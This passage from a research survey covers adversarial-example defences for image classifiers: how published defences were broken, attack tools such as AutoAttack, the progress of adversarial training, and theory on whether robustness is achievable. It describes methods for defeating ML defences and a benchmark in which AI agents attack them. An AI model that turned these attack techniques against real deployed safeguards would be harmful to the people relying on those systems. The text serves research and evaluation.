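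| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 46% | 47% |

The rows use different data sets and budgets, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. The randomized defences did badly, though Carlini and Wagner had recommended randomness a year earlier. The researchers who proposed random resizing had considered an attack that covers many random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Averaging over a sample of those choices was enough to reduce accuracy to zero.

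### Did practice improve after the 2019 guide?

In February 2019, researchers from both sides of these disputes, including Carlini, Athalye, Goodfellow, Papernot and Mądry, published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. It calls robustness a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack works. The guide asks defenders to try as hard as they can to break their own defence once they have finished it. It says that running existing attacks with default settings isn't enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks against other defences. It also requires anyone who claims to have broken a defence to stay within that defence's stated threat model.

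The guide came with a checklist, and some researchers answered it item by item. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) does this in an appendix. Its entry on adaptive attacks lists three methods, but two are standard attacks and only the third was designed for the model being tested. This doesn't mean the defence failed, but it shows how easily researchers can treat a checklist as a formality.

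Testing did become more serious. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and got around every one. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences confirmed the results, and the other didn't reply.

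The failures were less crude than in 2018, and most came from an adaptive attack that didn't fit the defence:

- k-Winners Take All keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, which deliberately makes the loss jump around. Its authors assumed that gradient attacks are always the strongest kind. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly different copies of each image, and accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%.
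- A detector called The Odds are Odd assumed that adversarial images react more strongly to random noise than ordinary ones do. Tramèr and colleagues copied the class scores of an ordinary image from another class and made the result stable under noise. The reported detection rate of 71.4% fell to zero.
- A defence based on error-correcting codes took the exponential of its scores and then the logarithm. On paper these two operations cancel out, but on a computer they made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing them broke the defence.
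- One complicated classifier used so much randomness that it misclassified ordinary images 5–10% of the time. An attacker could simply submit the same picture until it got one wrong.

Careful authors could fail too. One defence, built from adversarially trained detectors, had a simple design and showed no obvious signs of masking. It had been tested with a sensible adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to survive. But the attack's loss function was flawed. The attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, when fooling one would have been enough, and so wasted part of its budget. A corrected attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another.

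Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so the fact that they broke all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for the literature. But they settled on the list before they knew the results, and they reported every case. They also needed no new techniques. Attackers had to invent BPDA in 2018, but by 2020 the tools existed, and the remaining difficulty was applying them thoroughly.

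Croce and Hein drew a different lesson in the same year. They noticed that papers trying to follow the 2019 guide still got their evaluations wrong, blamed the lack of a test that works without expert tuning, and built AutoAttack to provide one. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. A third searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and never uses a gradient.

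One of the PGD versions uses a loss that a defence can't disable by inflating its scores. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, the basic form of the loss is

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

The new loss is a ratio, so multiplying every score by a thousand scales its numerator and denominator equally and leaves it unchanged, whereas the same scaling can change the ordinary loss. With the new loss, PGD came within 12 percentage points of the best attack on every model.

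Tramèr and colleagues thought that no automated tool could be enough, because for any fixed attack somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of those it only partly succeeded where their own attacks succeeded completely. Croce and Hein didn't really disagree, since they presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. Some later authors still treated that minimum as sufficient.

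### Sabre

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a defence called Sabre, which filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. In the reported tests on CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) pointed out that some of the results reported for the Sabre defence were impossible. The Sabre paper reported about 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image solid grey, and no classifier can tell one grey square from another. On a speech data set, the model was more accurate under attack (up to 95.68%) than without one (83.57%). Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 guide and screenshots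 of the Sabre paper, and it found both problems.

The cause was one line in the evaluation code, which wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA even though the filter already had a usable gradient. Attackers had invented BPDA to undo gradient masking, but here it caused masking by replacing the usable gradient with a worse one. Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the original attack on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. Accuracy fell below 5%, and to zero with 100 attack steps instead of 7. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it also fell to zero.

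The defence's developers accepted this result but released a modified version that rounded the pixels, a step the paper had never mentioned. The rounding function's gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples, and Carlini got around it with another one-line change. Two more versions followed, and he broke each with a similarly small edit. For the last one, he only had to reverse the direction of the attacker's steps, which brought accuracy down to 4%. The exchange took about a month.

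According to the reply to Carlini, Sabre used "adaptive attacks" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and left designing attacks against Sabre itself for future work. The reply was also that Carlini's point about grey images was sound in theory but didn't guarantee that any attack would find such images. This second argument is weak because an attacker doesn't have to search for a grey square. The reply also gives up most of what makes a defence useful, since real attackers aren't restricted to the methods in a paper.

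### Ensemble everything everywhere

In August 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that gave a network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions, took predictions from many of its layers, and combined them with a voting rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single confident layer. The method needed little compute and, in its basic form, no adversarial training. Attacks on it also produced changes that people could recognize, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Researchers had already seen such changes in models that really were robust, so they looked like independent evidence of robustness.

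Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, ran the released code and roughly reproduced the reported results, with AutoAttack leaving 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder version with a hundred classes. They then tested the attack itself by modifying the model so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original evaluation found one for only 60% of images.

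In their own attack on the CIFAR-10 model, each correction lowered accuracy further. PGD with 500 steps brought it to 54%. It fell to 33% when they built the adversarial images against a copy of the model that used simple averaging instead of CrossMax, then used those images on the real model. Averaging over the defence's random noise lowered it to 28%, and a different loss with more steps lowered it to 11%. On CIFAR-100 the final figure was 14%. These figures are rough because each comes from 100 test images, but the overall drop is far larger than the uncertainty.

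In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) showed that the first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack had exceeded the permitted budget by up to twenty times. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and thanked Fort. They now recommend saving the finished adversarial images and checking them with a separate program.

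Fort maintained that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when attackers respect the budget. The corrected figures are compatible with that, because an ordinary network would score about zero, but 11% is far below 62%. The strongest models in the original paper were larger or combined the method with adversarial training, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't test them because they hadn't been released.

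### Can AI agents do the testing?

If breaking defences is now mostly a matter of applying known techniques carefully, AI systems might be able to take over the job. AutoAdvExBench tests this by giving an AI agent a defence's paper and code and asking it to produce adversarial images that defeat the defence. Scoring is automatic, since a computer can check whether the defended model misclassifies the images.

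Carlini, Rando and colleagues began with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. They spent a few hours on each but got only 46 running. The others failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The 46 papers contained 51 implementations, to which they added 24 tidy versions of defences from a self-study course.

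In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* reported that an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The best agent on the real defences broke 21%. In the later conference version, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, while several agents combined broke 37% and 87%. The agents struggled most with messy research code, which human evaluators also have to deal with.

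The project's public attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover models up to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and none from 2026. AI systems have since become much better at long programming tasks, so the 2025 scores probably understate what agents can do now. A high score would still leave some doubt about individual defences, because the benchmark simplifies some of them and an agent's training data may include published attacks.

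### Why did authors and reviewers keep missing the failures?

When researchers test a defence, a mistake in the attack makes the defence look better. They see the high score they were hoping for and have little reason to keep checking, whereas in most of machine learning a programming mistake makes the results worse and prompts them to look for it. Sabre's misplaced wrapper is an extreme example, but an attack with too few steps or a badly scaled loss has the same effect.

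The attacks people ran by default made this more likely. Many early detectors faced only fast, weak attacks, including the one-step method, which Goodfellow and colleagues designed to illustrate a theory about linearity, not to test defences. One of the randomized defences at ICLR 2018 also faced only a one-step attack. Later authors used PGD and, after 2020, AutoAttack, but often with standard settings. Against *Ensemble everything everywhere*, AutoAttack succeeded 52% of the time on CIFAR-100, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 85% of the time.

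Even an honest and competent test can't prove that a defence is secure because, as Athalye and colleagues noted, an attacker needs only one method that works. Trying more inputs at random hardly helps. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion times. Researchers also usually test their own defences, after months of work on the idea and with a deadline approaching.

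Reviewers didn't correct for this, and may have made it worse. Carlini thinks they are drawn to bold results, because near-perfect robustness is more exciting than a small gain. If he is right, reviewers were selecting for mistakes, since a broken evaluation is the easiest way to get a spectacular number. This is his judgement from examining many of these papers, not a measured result. But Sabre was the second defence in two years to get into the same conference with what he considered an obviously flawed evaluation.

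Authors also seem to have faced few consequences for overclaiming. Tramèr and colleagues broke a defence called ME-Net in 2020, but Sabre still used it for comparison four years later and didn't mention the break, although its authors knew about it. Breaking a single defence usually doesn't count as a research contribution, so attackers tend to wait until they can publish eight or ten breaks at once. Most defences never get an independent test. Attackers have publicly broken about thirty, a small part of the literature, and nobody knows how the rest would do, although the results for the tested ones aren't encouraging.

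### The defences that survived

A few defences did hold up. At ICLR 2018, Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy reported in the two papers based on adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues had already run every check for masked gradients that Athalye's team listed. The other paper, on cascade adversarial training, left little to disprove because it had reported just 16% accuracy under a strong attack.

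Croce and Hein found a similar divide among the 25 CIFAR-10 models they tested at a budget of 8/255. Sixteen were within six percentage points of their reported accuracy. The other nine lost more than eleven points each, and most lost over twenty. The most robust models all used some form of adversarial training.

Some of the broken defences still provided a little robustness. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net's underlying classifier on its own, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, even though it hadn't been adversarially trained. They stressed that they were dismissing only the evidence for the thirteen defences, not the ideas behind them.

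In late 2024, Zhang and colleagues named three approaches that had lasted: adversarial training, certified defences, and randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Carlini and Wagner's hope for randomness therefore partly came true, but only once researchers had found a way to prove guarantees for defences that used it.

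## How far did adversarial training get?

Adversarial training held up when most other defences broke, and every model near the top of RobustBench now uses some form of it. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached about 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and expected larger networks and more work along the same lines to produce a properly robust model. The best models now reach around 74 or 75%, and roughly three-quarters of that improvement came before 2021.

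### How it works

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has changed each image as harmfully as the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ and their correct labels $y$, drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$. For the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. For the outer minimum, the developer chooses network weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no permitted change can fool the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses.

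Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, PGD first attacks the network as it currently stands. On CIFAR-10 this meant seven steps of 2/255 each, from a random starting point within the budget of 8/255. The developer then updates the weights once, using the attacked images with their correct labels:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{*},\,y),$$

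where $\delta^{*}$ is the change that PGD found and $\eta$ is the size of the update. The next batch faces a fresh attack on the new weights.

Changing the weights can also change which $\delta$ is the worst one, so this update might not make the network more robust. Danskin's theorem shows that the developer can ignore this effect if the loss is smooth and $\delta^{*}$ is the worst change. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but they used the update anyway because the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

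Even a perfect solution on the training images wouldn't guarantee robustness on new ones, and in practice the gap is large. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked one of the best CIFAR-10 networks with a version of PGD. The network correctly classified 93.4% of the attacked training images but only 73.9% of the attacked test images.

The attack accounts for most of the compute. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a seven-step attack needs seven of each before each weight update. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that an update with the now common ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Estimates for whole training runs vary more. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training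 at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times.

### Why network size mattered

Mądry and colleagues thought that robust classification needs a bigger network than ordinary classification, and gave a geometric reason. Each training image is a point, and an ordinary classifier has to draw a boundary that puts each point on the correct side. A robust classifier has to keep a box around each point on the correct side too, since the attacker may move the image anywhere inside that box. A straight line that separates the points may cut through several boxes, so the robust boundary has to bend more.

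Their experiments were consistent with this. Very small networks could learn to classify handwritten digits with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they assigned every image to the same class. As the team repeatedly doubled the network's size, the loss on attacked images fell. For CIFAR-10, they made a standard network's layers ten times wider.

Making networks larger didn't make up for training them on a weak attack. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle only the narrow set of images those attacks produce, and had no robustness against PGD.

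### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench lets readers compare seven years of results under the same attack. The table shows the main improvements in the record for L-infinity attacks at 8/255.

| Year | Robust accuracy | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | Adversarial training with PGD |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Extra unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | A much larger network, also with extra photographs |
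| 2021 | 66.56% | Better ways of varying the training images |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model |
| 2023 | 71.07% | Changes to the network's design |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images and a better balance between network size and data |

Part of the early gain came from changing the loss. TRADES, a 2019 method, trains the network to classify clean images correctly and to give similar outputs for the clean and attacked versions of each image. It reached 53.08% accuracy on attacked images, with a very slightly smaller perturbation limit, and later record holders also used it.

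More data made the biggest difference. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, which is enough for ordinary classification but apparently not for robust classification. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) added unlabelled photographs. A classifier can guess their labels, and developers can then use them in adversarial training.

The entries for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) help separate the effect of data from that of network size. The paper's largest network scored 57.14% when trained without extra photographs and 65.87% with them, a gain of almost nine points. Among networks trained with extra photographs, the largest scored only about three points higher than a much smaller one.

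Researchers then found that they could generate the extra data. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures, and one trained on CIFAR-10's own training images can produce as many new ones as a developer can afford. In 2021, a network trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 66.10%, almost the same as the best network trained with extra real photographs. Two years later, a network of the same design reached 70.69% with half as many synthetic images from a better diffusion model.

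Wu, Song and colleagues measured the effect of synthetic data in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained the same network on different mixtures of real and generated images and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD. When trained only on real images, the network classified 56.9% of the attacked images correctly. With nine generated images for every real one, that rose to 73.8%, and accuracy on unattacked images rose from 77% to 94%. Training on synthetic images alone worked almost as well as the best mixture.

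Small networks trained without extra data have improved much less. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small network's AutoAttack score from 44.28% to 47.28% by adding a new module. The module seemed to add 9.5 points under 20 steps of PGD, but most of that gain disappeared under AutoAttack, which is a stronger test. According to RobustBench, a similar small network had already reached 58.50% in 2021 using 100 million synthetic images.

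### Is the record really 75.28%?

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models. He reports that the most robust network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. These are the correct AutoAttack figures, but a stronger attack has lowered the robust accuracy.

The network is the 73.71% record holder from 2024 with an addition by Amini and colleagues called MeanSparse. Inside a network, each image produces long lists of intermediate values, arranged in channels. MeanSparse calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel over the training images, and then removes small variations around the mean:

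$$a' = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le k\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the original value, $a'$ is the value the network uses instead, and $k$ is a number the developer picks by trial. The idea is that common values near the mean carry little information about the image, so the network can do without them, and replacing them keeps an attacker from exploiting them. The method needs no retraining, only one pass over the training images.

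The output is flat around the mean, which masks gradients just as rounding the pixel values does. Amini and colleagues acknowledged this problem but argued that their method was still useful, because it also helped against black-box attacks and their own adaptive attack lowered the score only slightly.

RobustBench now lists a result from AutoAttack's two PGD attacks combined with BPDA, the technique for getting a usable gradient past such a step. This lowers the score to 73.10%, below the 73.71% that the same network scores without MeanSparse. Another CIFAR-10 network scores 68.94% with MeanSparse and 71.07% without it, and a CIFAR-100 network scores 42.25% with it and 42.66% without. In all three cases, the apparent improvement disappeared once the attack took MeanSparse into account.

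The same thing had happened in 2021, when a network with an added component based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record by almost five points. Adding adversarial images made against the underlying network lowered the score to 64.20%. Croce and colleagues had invited outside attacks because they rightly worried that researchers would fit their defences to AutoAttack.

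The leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 result is 73.71%, but Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% at a 2025 conference. They used a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate, and trained it five times as long as their baseline. Their result isn't on the leaderboard, and they compared it with the older record of 71.07%, which makes the advance look larger than it was. But they didn't add any step that obviously blocks gradients, so there is less reason to doubt their score than MeanSparse's.

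Activity on the leaderboard seems to have declined. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 CIFAR-10 models for this budget, the newest of which dates from 2024.

### Larger pictures

The same recipe worked on ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, half that of CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that minor changes to a network's design, mainly to the part that first processes the image, made it significantly more robust. The changes helped even more against kinds of attack the network hadn't trained on.

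Wang and colleagues then trained a network with a billion parameters, up from about 200 million in the largest earlier networks, on more than a billion images from the web. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record.

To keep the computation manageable, most of the training used shrunken images and a one-step attack, with only a short final stage at full size with three steps. In a test on a smaller network, shrinking the images cut the computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only two points. Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each image to its caption, using an existing text model.

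Their network was trained only against L-infinity attacks, but it also beat the best comparable networks by about 14 points on L2 attacks and 13 points on L1 attacks, which limit the total change over all pixels. Adversarial training can therefore protect against kinds of attack not used in training. In June 2024, Amini and colleagues reported 62.12% as an ImageNet record, which was above everything on the leaderboard but well below Wang's figure.

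### Could more scale finish the job?

Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the 73.71% record, wanted to know whether the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 would yield to more computing power. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. One has this form when the synthetic images are as good as real ones:

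$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants they estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and data set grow, but $E$ doesn't, so it sets a minimum loss and thus a maximum accuracy. $E$ is higher when the synthetic images are poorer.

The formulas were useful in the short run. According to them, the previous record holder was too big for the amount of data it was trained on. The team then trained a network less than a third of the size on more data, using the same total computation, and it scored almost a point higher.

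The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. The team put human performance at about 90% too, and reaching it would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors of the time, and roughly a billion times the computation used to set their record.

The exact ceiling is doubtful because it comes from extending a curve across nine orders of magnitude, and it applies only to the network designs and training methods studied. The prediction of slow progress is more reliable because it needs much less extrapolation.

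### Pictures that no longer show the right thing

The test itself may account for some of the ceiling. A change of 8/255 is supposed to be too small to alter what a picture shows, but CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and attacks on robust networks often change features that people also rely on. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network.

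The people got about 64% of these images right on average, much less than on the unaltered versions. If they and GPT-4 had each got all of the other 7,371 images right, overall accuracy would be 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

The team called an image valid if at least two of the four people gave the correct class, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. Some showed nothing recognizable. In 39% of the invalid images, most people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else.

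This was a small study, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The attacks also targeted the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well humans would resist attacks on their own vision. The figure is close to the ceiling that the formulas predict. The team took this as support for both numbers, but the match could be a coincidence.

The study is more convincing on the narrower point that nobody should expect 100% on this test. But the invalid images explain little of the gap between the networks and humans. Removing them raises the best network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, which leaves the gap at about 17 points.

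### What forecasters expected

In August 2021 a machine learning research group started a contest in which forecasters predicted the best results on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasts show how fast informed outsiders thought robustness would improve once several years of results were available. They were made after the claims from 2017 to 2019, so they can't show what researchers believed then.

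| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Specialist knowledge exams (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only one of the four areas where progress fell short of the forecast. The error was much smaller than the one on mathematics and lay within the forecasters' 90% range. But according to RobustBench, a network had already reached 66.6% in March 2021, so the forecasters had expected the record to rise by almost four points, to 70.4%, and it hadn't moved. It passed that level in 2023.

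The June 2022 mathematics result had already beaten the later forecasts of 21% for 2023 and 31% for 2024, and it nearly matched the 52% forecast for 2025. Over the three years to June 2025, the CIFAR-10 record rose by about seven points on the leaderboard, or about eight if Wu's result is included.

This contrast supports only limited conclusions. The mathematics benchmark was new and few people had worked on it, so large early jumps were more likely than on a problem that researchers had studied for years. The prizes also averaged only about $20 per forecaster for each question and year. Still, the forecasters expected robustness to improve by only four points, so the slow progress can't be explained entirely by impossible expectations.

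### Failure, slow success or the wrong target?

Adversarial training is best described as a slow success. Under attack, an ordinary network misclassifies essentially every CIFAR-10 image, Mądry's network misclassified 56%, and the best networks now misclassify about 26%. Mądry and colleagues were right that larger networks and more work would help, and nobody has replaced their basic method. But record accuracy under attack rose by almost 22 points in the first three years and only about eight in the next four, and it has barely moved since.

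The target's flaws can't explain why networks still do so much worse than people on the valid images. They matter more for what a higher score would mean. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two classifiers' answers. Seventeen other robust classifiers agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't describe everyday performance, but they show that a network can score well on the standard test and still separate classes differently from people.

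Adversarial training has so far failed to provide security. An attacker who can choose which picture to alter needs only one that works, and about one in four still works even under the rules of the CIFAR-10 test.

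## Is robustness impossible, or only costly?

In 2018 several groups of theorists asked why robust classifiers were so hard to build. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists.
- One exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
- The data is sufficient, but finding the classifier takes too much computation.
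- Researchers haven't found the right method yet.

Theorists proved results supporting each of the pessimistic answers, and also proved that robustness can conflict with accuracy. But every proof concerns artificial data or data that meets certain conditions, which photographs may not meet.

### Does geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained a network on a very simple task, telling apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points along the inner sphere still found mistakes at an average distance of only 0.18 from their starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000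 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is that in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Suppose a model misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere. The mistakes are farthest from everything else when they form a single round cap at one pole, but even a small cap reaches almost to the equator. The average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is therefore at most about

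$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21. A model has to make 10,000 times fewer mistakes just to double the distance.

This limit doesn't rule out a perfect classifier. Bubeck and colleagues pointed out that one is easy to build for this task, because a point's distance from the centre determines its class. Gilmer and colleagues found that the limit was much looser for real images. On handwritten digits, they constructed a set of mistakes that covered 1% of the data and lay at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with a similar error rate had mistakes at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry allowed a model about five times as robust.

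Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general result. With pixel values between 0 and 1, every possible image is a point in a cube with one dimension per value. Let $U$ be the highest density of a class, where $U=1$ means that its images fill the cube evenly. Take any classifier that assigns at most half of the cube to that class. The share of the class's images that it either misclassifies or that an attacker can make it misclassify with an L2 change of $\varepsilon$ is at least

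$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If a class fills half the cube evenly, $U=2$, and a change of length 1 is enough for at least 98.6% of its images. This is small because the cube for CIFAR-10-sized images measures about 55 between opposite corners.

The bound guarantees nothing on the field's main test, though, which allows L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. The same formula applies to these changes, but it gives a number below zero. Shafahi and colleagues noticed this and argued that the weakness was not just a flaw in their proof.

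The bigger problem is that $U$ may be enormous for photographs. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a class of photographs may occupy a tiny part of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged this too, and called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the way of measuring changes. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raised the related objection that if natural images sit well inside their class's region, the geometric argument doesn't explain why attacks on them work.

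Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the condition on real pictures. They fitted a box around each class of images and measured its volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, a typical class's box took up roughly $10^{-1067}$ of the cube. A box that small makes $U$ so large that the theorem guarantees nothing until the attacker's L2 budget reaches about 28, or 56 times the usual one. The volume is a rough estimate, because they had 300 original photographs per class and added altered copies to enlarge the set, but it would have to be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude for the theorem to guarantee anything at the usual budget.

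A small volume doesn't make a class safe. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small volume, but the classes also have to be far enough apart. And when Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked networks trained at different resolutions, the networks were easier to fool on larger pictures. For one adversarially trained network, the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images fell more than fivefold between 64 and 400 pixels square. The researchers couldn't say whether the cause was the data or the design of the networks.

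There is also direct evidence that geometry doesn't fully explain why models lack robustness. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated the limit geometry places on robustness for standard image sets and found that in most settings the best models fell far short of it. But *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a limit calculated without considering the labels is too high, so the gap may overstate the room for improvement.

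### Do robust models need more data?

In 2018 an adversarially trained network could correctly classify nearly all of CIFAR-10's training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues suspected in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that the training set was too small.

They studied artificial data in which each example is its class's average pattern plus random noise. Ignoring constants, the pattern has a size of about 1 in each of $d$ features, and the noise has a size of about $d^{1/4}$, which is about 7.4 for the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image. A learner can use a single example as a template for its class. Each entry in the template is mostly noise, but the errors largely cancel over thousands of features, so the template classifies 99% of new examples correctly.

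An attacker pushes every feature against the matching entry in the template, so the errors add up instead of canceling. The learner has to reduce the noise by averaging examples. Averaging $n$ of them divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so it shrinks to the size of the pattern only after about $\sqrt{d}$ examples, or 55 in this case. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better than this against an attacker with a fixed L-infinity budget.

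The result depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is either −1 or +1, and rounding each feature to the nearer of those values undoes any change smaller than 1. One training example is then enough, even with an attacker. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which helps explain why they were so much easier to defend than CIFAR-10. Adding a rounding step made a digit classifier more robust but had no noticeable effect on CIFAR-10.

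The prediction about data held up well. Extra photographs, and later millions of synthetic images, produced most of the improvement in the CIFAR-10 record. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that it is hard to learn robust classifiers that work on new images, and that the amount of training data matters a lot.

But the original training data may already have contained enough information. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, under fairly standard assumptions, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time can identify it from relatively few examples. The success of synthetic images fits this view, because the generators that made them were trained on CIFAR-10 itself and so added little new information. Existing training methods apparently couldn't extract enough of the information in the original set without the synthetic images.

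### Could a robust model be too hard to find?

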